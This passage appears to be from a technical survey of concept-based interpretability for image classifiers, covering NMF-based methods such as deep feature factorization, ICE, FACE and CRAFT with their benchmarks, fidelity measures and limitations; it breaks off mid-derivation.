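The photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark, often contain several objects seen from different angles. Collins and colleagues sorted them into 20 sets by class, with 69 to 2,008 images each, and used k = 1 to find the object common to each set. They drew a box around the largest connected region of each mask and counted the box as correct if its IoU with a true box exceeded 50%.

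On average, 42.87% of the boxes were correct, or 43.51% with the CRF, against 41.97% for the best earlier method. That method also used a network's activations, but it grouped channels rather than patches and produced only one heatmap per image, so it could not separate parts. The average gain was small, and results varied widely between classes. Factorization found 79% of the cats but only 4% of the chairs. It did much better than the earlier methods on dogs (67% against at most 51%) and much worse than the best of them on cars (46% against 65%).

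For parts, they used PASCAL-Parts, which adds outlines of parts such as heads, legs and wings to photographs from a later edition of the benchmark. They compared their method, with k = 3, to three supervised methods on cows and horses. A person still had to name the atoms, but could do so from the heatmaps of five images out of about 140. The table gives the average IoU in percent.

| Method | Cow: head | Cow: neck and torso | Cow: legs | Horse: head | Horse: neck and torso | Horse: legs |
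|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part boxes with object outlines (supervised) | 26.77 | 53.79 | 11.18 | 37.32 | 60.35 | 27.47 |
| Part masks with object outlines (supervised) | 33.19 | 56.69 | 11.31 | 41.84 | 63.31 | 21.38 |
| Compositional model (supervised) | 41.55 | 60.98 | 30.98 | 47.21 | 66.74 | 38.18 |
| Deep feature factorization | 40.53 | 59.48 | 21.57 | 28.85 | 54.77 | 28.94 |
| Deep feature factorization with CRF | 45.20 | 58.87 | 24.60 | 31.05 | 53.18 | 28.81 |

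The compositional model has built-in assumptions about the size, hierarchy and symmetry of the parts. Factorization beat it only on cow heads, though it came close on cow torsos. Factorization also beat the two simpler supervised methods on the legs of both animals, but it scored lowest of all the methods on horse heads and torsos. This is a good result for a method that was not trained on labeled cow or horse parts, but the comparison covers only two classes.

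### Where the method fails

The heatmaps are coarse because each position on VGG-19's last grid corresponds to a square of 16 × 16 pixels, so small parts appear as blobs. In the aeroplane pictures, one atom consistently marked the wheels, but its IoU was low because the blobs were much larger than the wheels.

With a single atom (k = 1), NMF finds the pattern that most reduces reconstruction error, and Collins and colleagues warn that this pattern may mark the background rather than the object. For example, if every photograph of a cow also shows grass, the activations alone do not indicate that the cow is the subject.

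Raising k brings out more detail, but not always the detail people would choose. At k = 3, two of the three motorbike atoms matched the label "wheel". In the heatmaps, one marked the tops of wheels and the other the bottoms. Collins and colleagues say this distinction is too fine for the labels to capture. It may be a real pattern in the activations, but few people would call it a concept. At k = 4, an atom for people appeared, which is more useful because 60% of the motorbike photographs include a person.

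On iCoseg, the average IoU between each atom and its best-matching part peaked at a k between 3 and 5. An atom for the ankle would score badly against an outline of the whole leg, so the peak does not show that 3 to 5 is the right number of concepts.

The VGG networks all scored similarly on iCoseg, but ResNet-101, a deeper classifier, scored distinctly lower. Collins and colleagues do not explain the gap, which could come from how ResNet-101 represents parts or from the choice of layer.

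### One dictionary per image or one for all

In a paper that appeared in June 2018, Collins and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had previously applied NMF to the activations of a trained network. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), published on 6 March that year, had already applied NMF to the activations of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Collins and colleagues do not cite that article, although Saini and Papalexakis do in a paper from the same month as theirs. The claim to be first is therefore wrong as worded, but deep feature factorization differs from the March article in its shared dictionary and its measurements against labelled parts.

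A layer has hundreds of channels at every position, too many for a person to inspect, so Olah and colleagues flattened the feature map of one image and used NMF to reduce it to a few groups. Their interface shows what a neuron or group detects by synthesizing an image that strongly activates it. They preferred NMF because its groups seemed more independent and meaningful than those found without the non-negativity constraint, although NMF represented the activations less efficiently. They based this judgment on experience and did not measure it.

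They also pointed out that one can factorize gradients or attributions instead of activations. The gradient measures how the output would respond to small changes in each activation, so factorizing it would give groups that matter for changing the network's behaviour. Attributions estimate how much each activation contributed to the output, so factorizing them would give groups that explain the network's present behaviour.

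They disagree with Collins and colleagues about reusing the groups from one image on another, writing that this would not be effective and that each image needs its own set. Deep feature factorization depends on sharing atoms between images, and its results show that this can work, probably because its images had an object in common, so three or four atoms could describe them all reasonably well. A handful of atoms could not do the same for arbitrary photographs passing through a classifier with 1,000 classes.

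### Factorizing a chess network

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) applied a shared dictionary to a much more varied set of inputs. The AlphaZero program learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or labels, so any human concepts in its network cannot have come from categories that people gave it, as they might in an image classifier.

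The network's layers keep the shape of the board, with 256 channels for each of the 64 squares. McGrath and colleagues took 10,000 random positions and gave each square its own row in an activation matrix of 640,000 rows and 256 columns. They used NMF to extract 36 atoms from each of the network's 20 blocks of layers and laid each atom's coefficients over the board as a heatmap.

Some of the atoms were easy to interpret. One in the first block seemed to mark squares that a piece could reach by moving up to three squares diagonally. Longer moves appeared in later blocks, which makes sense because each convolution passes information only between adjacent squares. An atom in the third block appeared to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would help in calculating exchanges. Another seemed to mark good moves for the side to play, including the capture of an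 undefended queen.

Most atoms in the later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of atoms, or that the atoms may represent something too complex to understand without tracing it back to earlier layers. The heatmaps could also be misleading, because interpreting them requires assuming that the activations at a square describe that square and its surroundings, which the architecture encourages but does not enforce.

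Even the interpretations of the clear examples are tentative. They held for most of the 50 random positions shown, but McGrath and colleagues say that an interpretation is definitive only after quantitative tests, ideally ones that change the input and check whether the atom responds as expected.

### Parts in self-supervised transformers

Vision transformers have since replaced convolutional networks in much of this work. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and computes a vector for each, which can serve as a row of A, as the vector at each position in a feature map does. Researchers looking for object parts mostly use the DINO family of models, which are trained on images without labels. DINO patch vectors contain negative numbers, so ordinary NMF does not apply to them directly.

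Later methods still pool patches and share a dictionary, but usually with k-means or PCA instead of NMF. *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* (Amir, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) pools the patch vectors of all images and clusters them with k-means to find the common object, then clusters the object's patches again to find its parts. *Oh-A-DINO* (2025) describes a similar procedure that thresholds the first PCA component to separate the foreground, then uses a second PCA to divide the foreground consistently across objects. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) builds a classifier on the same idea. It assigns each foreground patch to exactly one part prototype of its class, then classifies new images by their similarity to the prototypes.

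These methods now perform worse than models trained specifically to find parts. *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes deep feature factorization as an early method that produces rough masks. The paper's model hides most of an image, fills the gaps with learned part vectors, and learns to restore the hidden patches, which pushes the part vectors to follow visible shapes.

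On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, they compare methods by the adjusted Rand index, which measures whether pairs of pixels from the same labelled part end up in the same discovered part. A score of 0 is expected by chance, and 100 is perfect agreement. With 16 parts, their model scored 66.56, while the k-means method of Amir and colleagues scored 26.14.

Some of that gap can be closed without training. In *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) re-ran the k-means method with DINOv2 features and object outlines from a separate segmentation model, which scored 35.10. They then divided each image into small regions along visible edges and clustered the average vector of each region instead of single patches, which raised the score to 46.00. On CelebA, a collection of faces, clustering patches did no better than chance,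 while clustering regions scored between 25 and 32.

Regions help because a patch often covers more than one part. Rawlekar and colleagues found this in 21.9% of the 26,459 patches they examined, and patches nearer a border between parts tended to have vectors that were harder to assign to a single part. K-means has to assign a mixed patch to one part, whereas a method with graded coefficients could describe it as partly head and partly body. Neither Rawlekar and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues include NMF in their main comparisons, so it is unclear whether graded coefficients would help in practice.

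Newer features locate whole objects much more accurately. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 66.1% correct boxes on PASCAL VOC 2007, up from 55.6% with DINOv2, using an algorithm that groups patches by similarity. These figures are not directly comparable with the 42.87% for deep feature factorization, because the task was to find any object in an image rather than the one common to a set of images.

Position can still affect a factorization that ignores the order of the rows. Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) found in *INSID3* that DINOv3's patch vectors encode where in the image a patch lies, so patches from two unrelated photographs can match just because both are on the left. A shared dictionary could then contain an atom for "left side" that looks like a concept. The effect is much weaker in DINOv2.

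To remove the position information, they pass an image of random noise through the network, which produces patch vectors that contain little besides position. They factorize these vectors with a singular value decomposition and remove the leading directions from the vectors of real images. This improved the matching of corresponding points between images by up to 6.6 percentage points. They keep the original vectors for grouping patches within a single image, because knowing which patches are close together helps with that task.

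## Reversing the factorization to measure what an explanation loses

Heatmaps don't show how much of a network's decision the atoms account for. Zhang and colleagues measure this with their method, invertible concept-based explanations (ICE), which replaces the original activations with ZD.

### From concepts back to a prediction

An analyst using ICE picks a layer, usually the last convolutional one, and applies NMF to its feature maps for training images of a single class, with one row of A per position. D then stays fixed. For a new image x, the analyst computes the activations, finds the non-negative code Z that best reconstructs them from D, and feeds ZD to the remaining layers g. This gives an approximate network, f̂(x) = g(ZD), whose output depends only on the information the concepts preserve.

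Zhang and colleagues compare f̂ with the original network f in two ways. For labels, they use the share of images that get the same prediction:

label fidelity = (images where f and f̂ predict the same class) / (all images).

For class scores, the raw numbers that the network computes before turning them into probabilities, they use the relative error:

relative error = Σ|f(x) − f̂(x)| / Σ|f(x)|.

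Suppose two images have scores of 10 and 8 for their class, and the rebuilt activations give 9 and 8.5. The relative error is 1.5/18, or about 8%. If the class still ranks first for both images, label fidelity is 100%. But if another class scores 9.2 on the first image's rebuilt activations, that image's label changes and label fidelity falls to 50%, while the relative error stays the same.

### Where the score splits exactly

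Many convolutional classifiers, including ResNet50, end with average pooling and one linear layer. Pooling replaces the feature map with the average of each channel over all positions. The linear layer multiplies these averages by a weight vector w for the class and adds a constant b, called the bias. If A holds the activations of one image, its class score is

score = mean(A)w + b.

Let E = A − ZD be the residual, the part that the concepts fail to rebuild. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and D is the same at every position, so

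score = mean(Z)Dw + mean(E)w + b.

The vector mean(Z) contains each atom's concept score, which is its average coefficient over the image. Dw contains each atom's concept weight, which is its dot product with w. The weights are the same for every image because neither D nor w depends on the input.

Suppose an image has concept scores (3, 1), concept weights (1.5, 0.5), a residual term of 0.4 and a bias of 0.1. The first concept contributes 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 and the second 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The class score is 4.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 5.5, of which 5.0 comes from the concepts. Running the network on ZD drops the residual and gives 5.1, a relative error of about 7%. An analyst can assign the 5.0 to named patterns but has no concept for the residual 0.4.

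Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove that in this linear setting the contributions and the bias add up to the rebuilt score, which equals the original score only if the residual term is zero.

The split is no longer exact at an earlier layer because the layers after it are non-linear. The effect of one concept then depends on what else is in the image, so ICE estimates each weight as an average derivative. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the last layer.

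The formula also shows why reconstruction error does not always reflect fidelity. Only the component of E's average along w affects the score. A residual of +2 at one position and −2 at another, in the same channel, adds to the reconstruction error but cancels out of the score. A small residual can change the score more if it points along a w with a large norm.

Kůr and colleagues give a general bound. If a change in the activations can change the output by at most L times as much, then the error in the output is at most L times the reconstruction error. For a single class score computed from pooled activations, L is the length of w. If that length is 2 and the pooled activations are off by 0.3, the score is off by at most 0.6. With many non-linear layers, L can be so large that the bound is useless. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) note in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations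 in Deep Neural Networks* that later layers can greatly magnify a small error from PCA in the middle of a network.

### How much PCA, NMF and clustering preserve

Zhang and colleagues measured fidelity on two ResNet50 classifiers, one for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and one for the 200 bird species of CUB. They factorized the activations of the last convolutional block separately for each class, using 5 to 50 concepts in steps of five, and tested on held-out images. For label fidelity, they considered only the top five classes, which is an easier test than choosing among all of them.

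PCA had the best fidelity on both measures, NMF was close behind, and clustering was worst, as one would expect from their reconstruction errors. The gap between PCA and NMF widened as the number of concepts grew. Zhang and colleagues add that their PCA, unlike NMF, could subtract a mean and use negative numbers.

They also propose discarding the network's final layers and using the approximate network as the classifier. With at least 30 concepts, accuracy fell by 2–5% with NMF and PCA, but the explanation matches the classifier exactly because the classifier computes its scores from the concepts alone. In related work, *FaCT* (2025) designs the network from the start so that its decisions can be traced faithfully to concepts. Its largest drop in ImageNet performance was under 3%.

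### Choosing the number of concepts

NMF users have to choose k in advance, and reconstruction error is a poor guide because it has no natural threshold. Fidelity is easier to judge, since an analyst can require the rebuilt activations to give the same label as the originals for, say, 95% of images, and raise k until they do. Zhang and colleagues suggest automating the choice this way. Fidelity should be measured on new images, because extra atoms can fit peculiarities of the images used for the factorization.

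Extra concepts stop helping at different points in different experiments. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (Mutahar and Miller, 2022) re-implemented ICE on groups of 4 to 14 bird species from CUB. At five concepts, label fidelity dropped sharply, in the worst cases to 20% or less, and it dropped more steeply when there were more species to tell apart. Using more than 15 concepts brought little further improvement. Fidelity averaged 88.93% over all settings, while a decision tree trained on the same concept scores reached 78.71%, so fidelity also depends on the model that turns concepts into predictions.

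Other methods choose k from the activation matrix alone. *Automatic Model-Order Selection for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization via Column ℓ2,0 Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty for every atom in use, so the algorithm drops atoms that improve the fit too little. It provably finds the true number of atoms if, among other conditions, the noise is at most a fifth of the smallest non-zero singular value of the noise-free matrix. Real activations may not have a true number of atoms in this sense. The method also does not use the network's output, so it could drop a rare pattern that determines the class.

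Fidelity usually rises with k, so it rarely gives a reason to stop adding atoms, even when the extra atoms split one recognizable concept into several obscure ones. A sensible procedure is to find the smallest k with acceptable fidelity and then inspect the atoms.

### Why high fidelity is not enough

Fidelity depends only on the product ZD, so two dictionaries that give the same product have the same fidelity, however different their atoms are. ICA and centred PCA are one such pair.

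The two dictionaries from the earlier NMF example explain the same score differently, even though both have perfect fidelity. The first has atoms (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), the second has atoms (1.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1.5), and both reconstruct the activation (2, 1, 1) exactly. If the class weights are w = (1, 0, −1) and the bias is zero, the score is 1. With the first dictionary, one concept is present and contributes 1. With the second, one concept contributes 2 and the other −1. An analyst would report a single piece of evidence for the class in the first case, and evidence both for and against it in the second.

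*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) proves that PCA and ICA recover the true concept directions when the concepts meet each method's assumptions, such as perpendicular directions for PCA and independence for ICA. High fidelity is not evidence that the concepts meet these assumptions.

Label fidelity can be perfect even when the explanation contains no information about individual images. Suppose the network correctly classifies a set of images from one class, and each image's pooled activations are replaced with the average over the set. Because the last layer is linear, the scores of the average activation are the averages of the images' scores. The correct class has the highest score for every image, so it also has the highest average score, and every label stays the same. A single atom, the class average, is therefore enough for perfect label fidelity. The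 problem would show up in the relative error, because the true scores vary from image to image and the rebuilt ones do not.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, human participants found PCA's concepts harder to recognize than NMF's, even though PCA had higher fidelity.

Yeh and colleagues use a related measure called completeness. They train a small network to turn concept scores back into activations, run the rest of the original network on these, and calculate

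completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the network − chance accuracy).

If the network is 90% accurate, guessing is 10% accurate and the concepts give 82%, completeness is 0.72/0.80 = 0.9. Completeness measures whether the concept scores contain the information, while fidelity tests one way of rebuilding the activations. Yeh and colleagues point out that a set of concepts can be almost complete and still make no sense to people, which they take as a sign that the network may rely on patterns that are hard to explain.

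They also give an example in which no concept can be credited with a share of the result. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of m independent coin flips come up heads. Someone who knows all but one of the flips can only guess the output, so completeness is 0. Knowing the last flip as well raises completeness to 1.

### FACE: fitting the predictions as well as the activations

ICE measures the lost output only after NMF has finished. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add the loss to the objective, so that the algorithm searches for a dictionary that preserves the predictions too. Let p be the class probabilities that the network computes from A, and q those it computes from ZD. FACE minimizes

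½‖A − ZD‖² + λ · KL(p‖q),

with Z and D non-negative. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q), is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over the classes. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets how much the predictions count relative to the activations.

Lee and Seung's multiplicative updates do not work with this extra term. FACE instead starts from the singular vectors of A, takes small steps that lower the total, and resets any negative entry to zero after each step. The network does not change. For 1,500 images of one class, the optimization took about 26 seconds on a single graphics card.

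The guarantee comes from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory:

Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ| ≤ √(2 · KL(p‖q)).

A small divergence therefore limits how far the probabilities can move. In one of Bhusal and colleagues' runs on ImageNet, the divergence averaged 0.302, which gives a limit of 0.777. The actual difference averaged 0.532, so about 27% of the probability moved between classes. The inequality holds for any factorization, including ICE's, but it does not guarantee that FACE will find a small divergence.

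A trained network has fixed weights, so the bound of Kůr and colleagues limits how much a given reconstruction error can change the predictions, although the bound may be loose. Bhusal and colleagues therefore go too far when they also argue that a low reconstruction error offers no control over predictions, on the grounds that the last layer could magnify any error without limit.

The experiments covered ten ImageNet classes, five classes from COCO (a collection of everyday scenes) and four attributes of CelebA faces. They used 25 concepts and only images that the network had classified correctly. Besides the divergence, Bhusal and colleagues report two scores for how well the top-ranked concepts account for the network's accuracy. For the deletion score, they remove concepts one by one, starting with the most important, and average the loss of accuracy. For the insertion score, they start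 with no concepts, add them in the same order, and average the accuracy. Higher is better for both. With 25 concepts, the deletion score cannot exceed 0.96, a value it reaches only if removing the first concept cuts accuracy from 100% to zero. The table gives the results for ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet50.

| Images | Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Insertion | Deletion |
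|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| ImageNet | FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.883 | 0.632 |
| COCO | CRAFT | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.861 | 0.691 |
| COCO | FACE | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.971 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.910 | 0.365 |
| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.953 | 0.604 |
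| CelebA | FACE | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.971 | 0.635 |

ICE always had the lowest reconstruction error, but on ImageNet and CelebA it also had the highest divergence. FACE had the best divergence, insertion and deletion scores on all three datasets. On COCO's "train" class, CRAFT's rebuilt activations gave the right label for only 40% of images, while FACE's did so for all. When Bhusal and colleagues varied the number of atoms, insertion and deletion scores on ImageNet and COCO rose sharply up to 25 atoms, then levelled off.

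It is less clear that the new term produced these gains. In a test on 10,000 ImageNet images, the divergence was 0.302 for every weight λ from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵. A weight of 10⁻²⁵ practically removes the term, and Bhusal and colleagues chose 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet. Larger weights raised the divergence to 0.420 at λ = 0.1 and 1.744 at λ = 10⁵. At the true minimum, a larger λ could not raise the divergence, so the algorithm must have stopped short of that minimum.

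The starting point had a much larger effect. For the "golf" class, FACE reached a divergence of 0.09 and a deletion score of 0.92 when it started from singular vectors, but 1.49 and 0.39 when it started from random numbers. Some of FACE's advantage over the older methods could therefore come from how it starts and optimizes. The divergence term also appears to matter. Replacing it with the squared difference between class scores lowered the ImageNet deletion score from 0.891 to 0.824, and on CelebA, which has only four classes, results kept improving up to a λ of about 10⁵.

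Bhusal and colleagues hope that matching the predictions will help separate useful concepts from spurious ones. The new term can change which product ZD the algorithm finds, but like the reconstruction error, it depends only on that product, so it is the same for any two dictionaries that give the same product.

The deletion score can also favor a dictionary that explains little. If one atom is close to the class average, removing it destroys nearly all the accuracy and inserting it restores nearly all of it. Such a dictionary would do very well on both the deletion and insertion scores but show little more than that the image looks typical of its class. FACE's importance scores are in fact concentrated on a few atoms. For CelebA's "gray hair" attribute, CRAFT highlighted the hair and FACE highlighted facial features. Bhusal and colleagues interpret those features as what the network really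 uses, but they did not test whether people understand FACE's concepts.

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal et al., 2026) repeated the comparison on 500 ImageNet classes. Bhusal worked on both papers, so this is not an independent check. With rebuilt activations, the classifier gave the original label at least 97.6% of the time for all three methods, but the deletion scores were 0.545 for ICE, 0.808 for CRAFT and 0.939 for FACE. The methods therefore ranked what mattered very differently despite nearly equal label fidelity.

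Akash and colleagues' own method fixes the code Z in advance, which removes much of the freedom to choose between dictionaries. A language model generates 25 phrases for a class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, then rates each phrase at each position of the image. These ratings become Z, and the algorithm learns only the dictionary D. The method's deletion score was 0.902, slightly below FACE's, and its insertion score was 0.973, slightly above FACE's 0.952. When the algorithm also learned Z, as in ordinary NMF, the rebuilt activations preserved accuracy just as well, but the deletion score fell sharply.

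## Factorizing image crops, splitting concepts and locating them in the image

In ICE and deep feature factorization, each row of the activation matrix represents one grid position. In CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization), by Fel and colleagues, each row represents a crop, a small rectangle cut from an image and passed through the network as if it were a whole image. Crops are easier for people to look at than grid positions. But CRAFT averages the activations over each crop, which discards the positions that the other methods use to draw heatmaps, so it needs another way to locate concepts. CRAFT also has a procedure for splitting concepts that are too broad.

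### From crops to concepts

To explain a class such as "chain saw", Fel and colleagues collect images that the network assigns to that class, whether or not the network is right. They want to understand the network rather than the people who labelled the data, and keeping only correct predictions could hide its biases. For example, if a classifier labels some snowy driveways that contain no shovel as "shovel", those mistakes are evidence that it associates snowy driveways with shovels.

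Fel and colleagues then take random rectangular crops from the images. Networks are often trained on crops, and rectangular crops need no filler, whereas ACE cut out irregular segments and filled the rest of the frame with a plain value, which can distort the activations. Each crop is run through the network up to the chosen layer, and its feature map is averaged over all positions to give one number per channel. Each crop's averages form a row of A, which NMF factorizes into Z and D. Fel and colleagues use k = 25 in all their experiments.

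*Lab 5 Concept-based Explainable AI* (Poeta, 2024), a university exercise, applies the procedure to 300 photographs of rabbits. It takes nine crops of 80 × 80 pixels from each photograph, which gives a matrix with 2,700 rows and 2,048 columns, one for each channel in the last convolutional block of ResNet50. With k = 10, the code has 2,700 × 10 entries and the dictionary has 10 × 2,048, so about 47,000 numbers approximate the matrix's 5.5 million. In the notes to their software, Fel and colleagues recommend using at least 500 images.

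An analyst interprets an atom by looking at the crops with the highest coefficients for it. For "chain saw", Fel and colleagues describe six atoms as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Only the first two are parts of a chain saw. When they repeated the extraction on a network with random weights, the concepts mostly grouped crops by colour. The recognizable concepts therefore depend on what the network learned, not only on cropping and NMF.

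CRAFT codes a new image much as ICE does, but it solves the non-negative least squares problem once, for the image's averaged activations, instead of at each position. The new image can be a whole photograph.

The size of the crops limits which concepts NMF can separate. If crops are so large that a rabbit's eye and nose nearly always appear together, their activations are averaged into the same rows, and NMF can't easily separate them into different atoms. Smaller crops help, but they show less context, and resizing them enlarges the details.

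Random cropping may also make concepts harder to recognize. In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues compared CRAFT with a method that places its crops where groups of channels are most active. Participants saw an example image and chose which of three groups of five images showed the same concept. The 216 participants scored 69.33% on average for CRAFT's concepts and 94.91% for the new method's.

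Bianchi and colleagues suggest that random crops included confusing images, and that some of CRAFT's ten concepts per class overlapped, which made the right answer hard to pick out. Their method also chooses k automatically, discards incoherent concepts and can merge similar ones. The 26-point gap therefore reflects several differences between the methods, and the experiment does not show how much comes from the crops.

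### Grass at the top and grass at the bottom

Fel and colleagues argue that ICE finds concepts tied to particular places in the image, for example treating grass at the bottom and grass at the top as different concepts. They do not test this claim, and it does not follow from the factorization.

ICE, like deep feature factorization, uses one dictionary for all positions, and Zhang and colleagues compute each position's code from its channel vector alone. Two patches of grass with the same channel vector therefore get the same code wherever they are.

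The criticism does apply to methods that learn a separate weight for each channel at each position. According to *Probing the Probes* (2025), researchers often train the linear classifiers behind concept activation vectors (CAVs) this way. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues trained CAVs on artificial images of coloured and textured shapes. When the striped examples had stripes only on the left, the CAV's weights were concentrated on the left, so it represented "stripes on the left" rather than stripes in general. When the stripes could be anywhere, the weights were even on average.

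In ICE, position could still matter if the network's activations depend on it. Convolutional networks usually pad the borders of an image with zeros, so a filter can respond differently near an edge, and later layers can carry this difference inwards. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed the same small picture in the top left or the bottom right of a larger image. A network with one convolutional layer learned to distinguish the two placements perfectly, even though it kept only each channel's maximum over all positions. Deeper networks could do this even when the picture was far from the border, and filters trained on ImageNet carried position further inwards than random filters.

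Grass at the top of a photograph may therefore have different activations from grass at the bottom, and NMF may then give them separate atoms. The two may also look different, since grass higher in the picture is often further from the camera. CRAFT avoids the border effect of the original photograph because it cuts out each crop before the network processes it. Kayhan and van Gemert point out that cropping a feature map afterwards can preserve information about position. Cropping first is therefore an advantage for CRAFT, but Fel and colleagues leave open how often ICE splits a concept by position.

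### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

The choice of layer also affects which concepts NMF can find. Towards the end of a classifier, activations for images of the same class become increasingly similar, which is called neural collapse. Fel and colleagues argue that different concepts merge as this happens, so an atom from a late layer may group crops that a person would see as unrelated.

For example, suppose a parachute classifier has one channel for canopies and another for harnesses in an earlier layer, and a channel in a later layer that adds the two. A crop of a canopy has earlier activations (3, 0), a crop of a harness has (0, 3), and both have a later activation of 3. The two crops' activation vectors are perpendicular in the earlier layer, but if no other channel in the later layer distinguishes them, no factorization of that layer can separate canopies from harnesses, however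 large k is.

CRAFT therefore lets an analyst split an unclear concept by going back to an earlier layer. To split atom j, it selects the crops whose coefficients in column j of Z are above that column's 90th percentile, which would be 270 of the 2,700 crops in the rabbit example. It computes these crops' activations at the earlier layer, averages them over positions and applies NMF again. The analyst can split any of the new atoms, called sub-concepts, in the same way.

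Fel and colleagues note that extracting concepts from the images of one class already splits a concept in this way. The class is the starting concept, and factorizing an earlier layer divides it into parts.

The procedure selects crops by their coefficient for the parent concept but then factorizes everything in them, including any content unrelated to that concept. If crops of canopies usually include some sky, the second factorization may return a "sky" sub-concept even though the parent atom had nothing to do with sky.

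The parent concept is also not the sum of its sub-concepts, because their atoms are vectors in different activation spaces. Nicolson and colleagues proved that adding a vector at one layer can have exactly the same effect on every input as adding another vector at a later layer only if the part of the network between them is a linear function plus a constant and possibly a function that repeats along the first vector. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition. In a ResNet50, even vectors for the same labelled concept, such as stripes, had different effects at different layers. A hierarchy of concepts from CRAFT shows how groups of crops divide, but it does not break down the network's calculation exactly.

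In their software documentation, Fel and colleagues list recursion as one of CRAFT's three main ingredients, but none of the documented functions performs it. An analyst has to select the crops and rerun the extraction at another layer manually.

### Testing the sub-concepts on people

Fel and colleagues tested whether sub-concepts are more coherent than the concepts they came from. The participants were unpaid volunteers, 36 who worked in machine learning and 37 without expertise in it.

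In the first test, participants saw five crops and had to find the one that came from a different concept of the same class. Each person did this 15 times for concepts and 15 times for sub-concepts. Random guessing would give 20% accuracy.

| Measure | Experts | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder found, concepts | 70.19% | 61.08% |
| Intruder found, sub-concepts | 74.81% | 67.03% |
| Sub-concept preferred | 76.1% | 74.95% |

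Both groups did well above chance, so the original concepts were already fairly coherent. Experts improved by 4.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Lay participants improved by about 6 points, which was barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.043). These results are weak evidence that splitting makes concepts easier to recognize.

For the last row of the table, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which of the two it fitted better. Both groups of participants chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time, more often than chance (p < 0.001). However, a crop will often look like a better match for a smaller group of similar images, whatever method produced that group. A stronger test would compare CRAFT's sub-concepts with groups of the same size from a second factorization at the original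 layer, to show whether using the earlier layer helps or whether any finer division would do as well.

### Differentiating the code

After pooling, an image's code is a single list of k coefficients, one per concept. It shows how much "dirt" the image contains, for example, but not where the dirt is. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes this as a general difficulty with methods that use only image-level information about concepts.

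Fel and colleagues locate concepts in the image by treating each concept's coefficient as an output of the network. Many existing methods can draw a heatmap for a class score by working out how the score depends on the pixels, and they can do the same for a coefficient. The gradient-based methods need the coefficient's derivative, but it is not obvious how to compute this because the coefficient comes from an optimization problem rather than an ordinary layer.

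Let a be the averaged activation vector of an image. Its code z solves

minimize ½‖a − zD‖² subject to z ≥ 0.

*The Lawson-Hanson Algorithm with Deviation Maximization* (2021) gives the conditions that a solution to this kind of problem must meet. They divide the coefficients into a positive set and a zero set. If an atom dⱼ has a positive coefficient, the residual a − zD must be perpendicular to dⱼ, since otherwise a small change in zⱼ would reduce the error. If the coefficient is zero, the dot product of the residual with dⱼ must be zero or negative. A negative zⱼ might reduce the error, but the constraint doesn't allow it.

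Let S be the set of atoms with positive coefficients, D_S the matrix of those atoms and z_S their coefficients. The other atoms contribute nothing, so the first condition becomes

(a − z_S D_S)D_Sᵀ = 0.

Moving the second term to the other side gives z_S D_S D_Sᵀ = aD_Sᵀ, and therefore

z_S = aD_Sᵀ(D_S D_Sᵀ)⁻¹.

This is ordinary least squares using only the atoms in S. *Fast Clustering and Topic Modeling Based on Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2015) also uses it once the positive set is known. The inverse exists as long as no atom in S is a linear combination of the others.

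While S stays the same, z_S is a linear function of a, so its derivative is the fixed matrix

V = D_Sᵀ(D_S D_Sᵀ)⁻¹.

Each column vⱼ of V gives the change in one coefficient per unit change in each channel. Coefficients with a strictly negative dot product in the second condition stay at zero under small changes, so their derivative is zero. When a changes enough for an atom to enter or leave S, the derivative jumps to a new fixed value. *Implicit differentiation of Lasso-type models for hyperparameter optimization* (2020) obtains a similar closed form for the Lasso, a regression method that also sets many coefficients to zero. That calculation also only requires inverting a small matrix for the non-zero coefficients.

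The earlier atoms d₁ = (2, 1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1, 2) provide an example. If both have positive coefficients, the columns of V are

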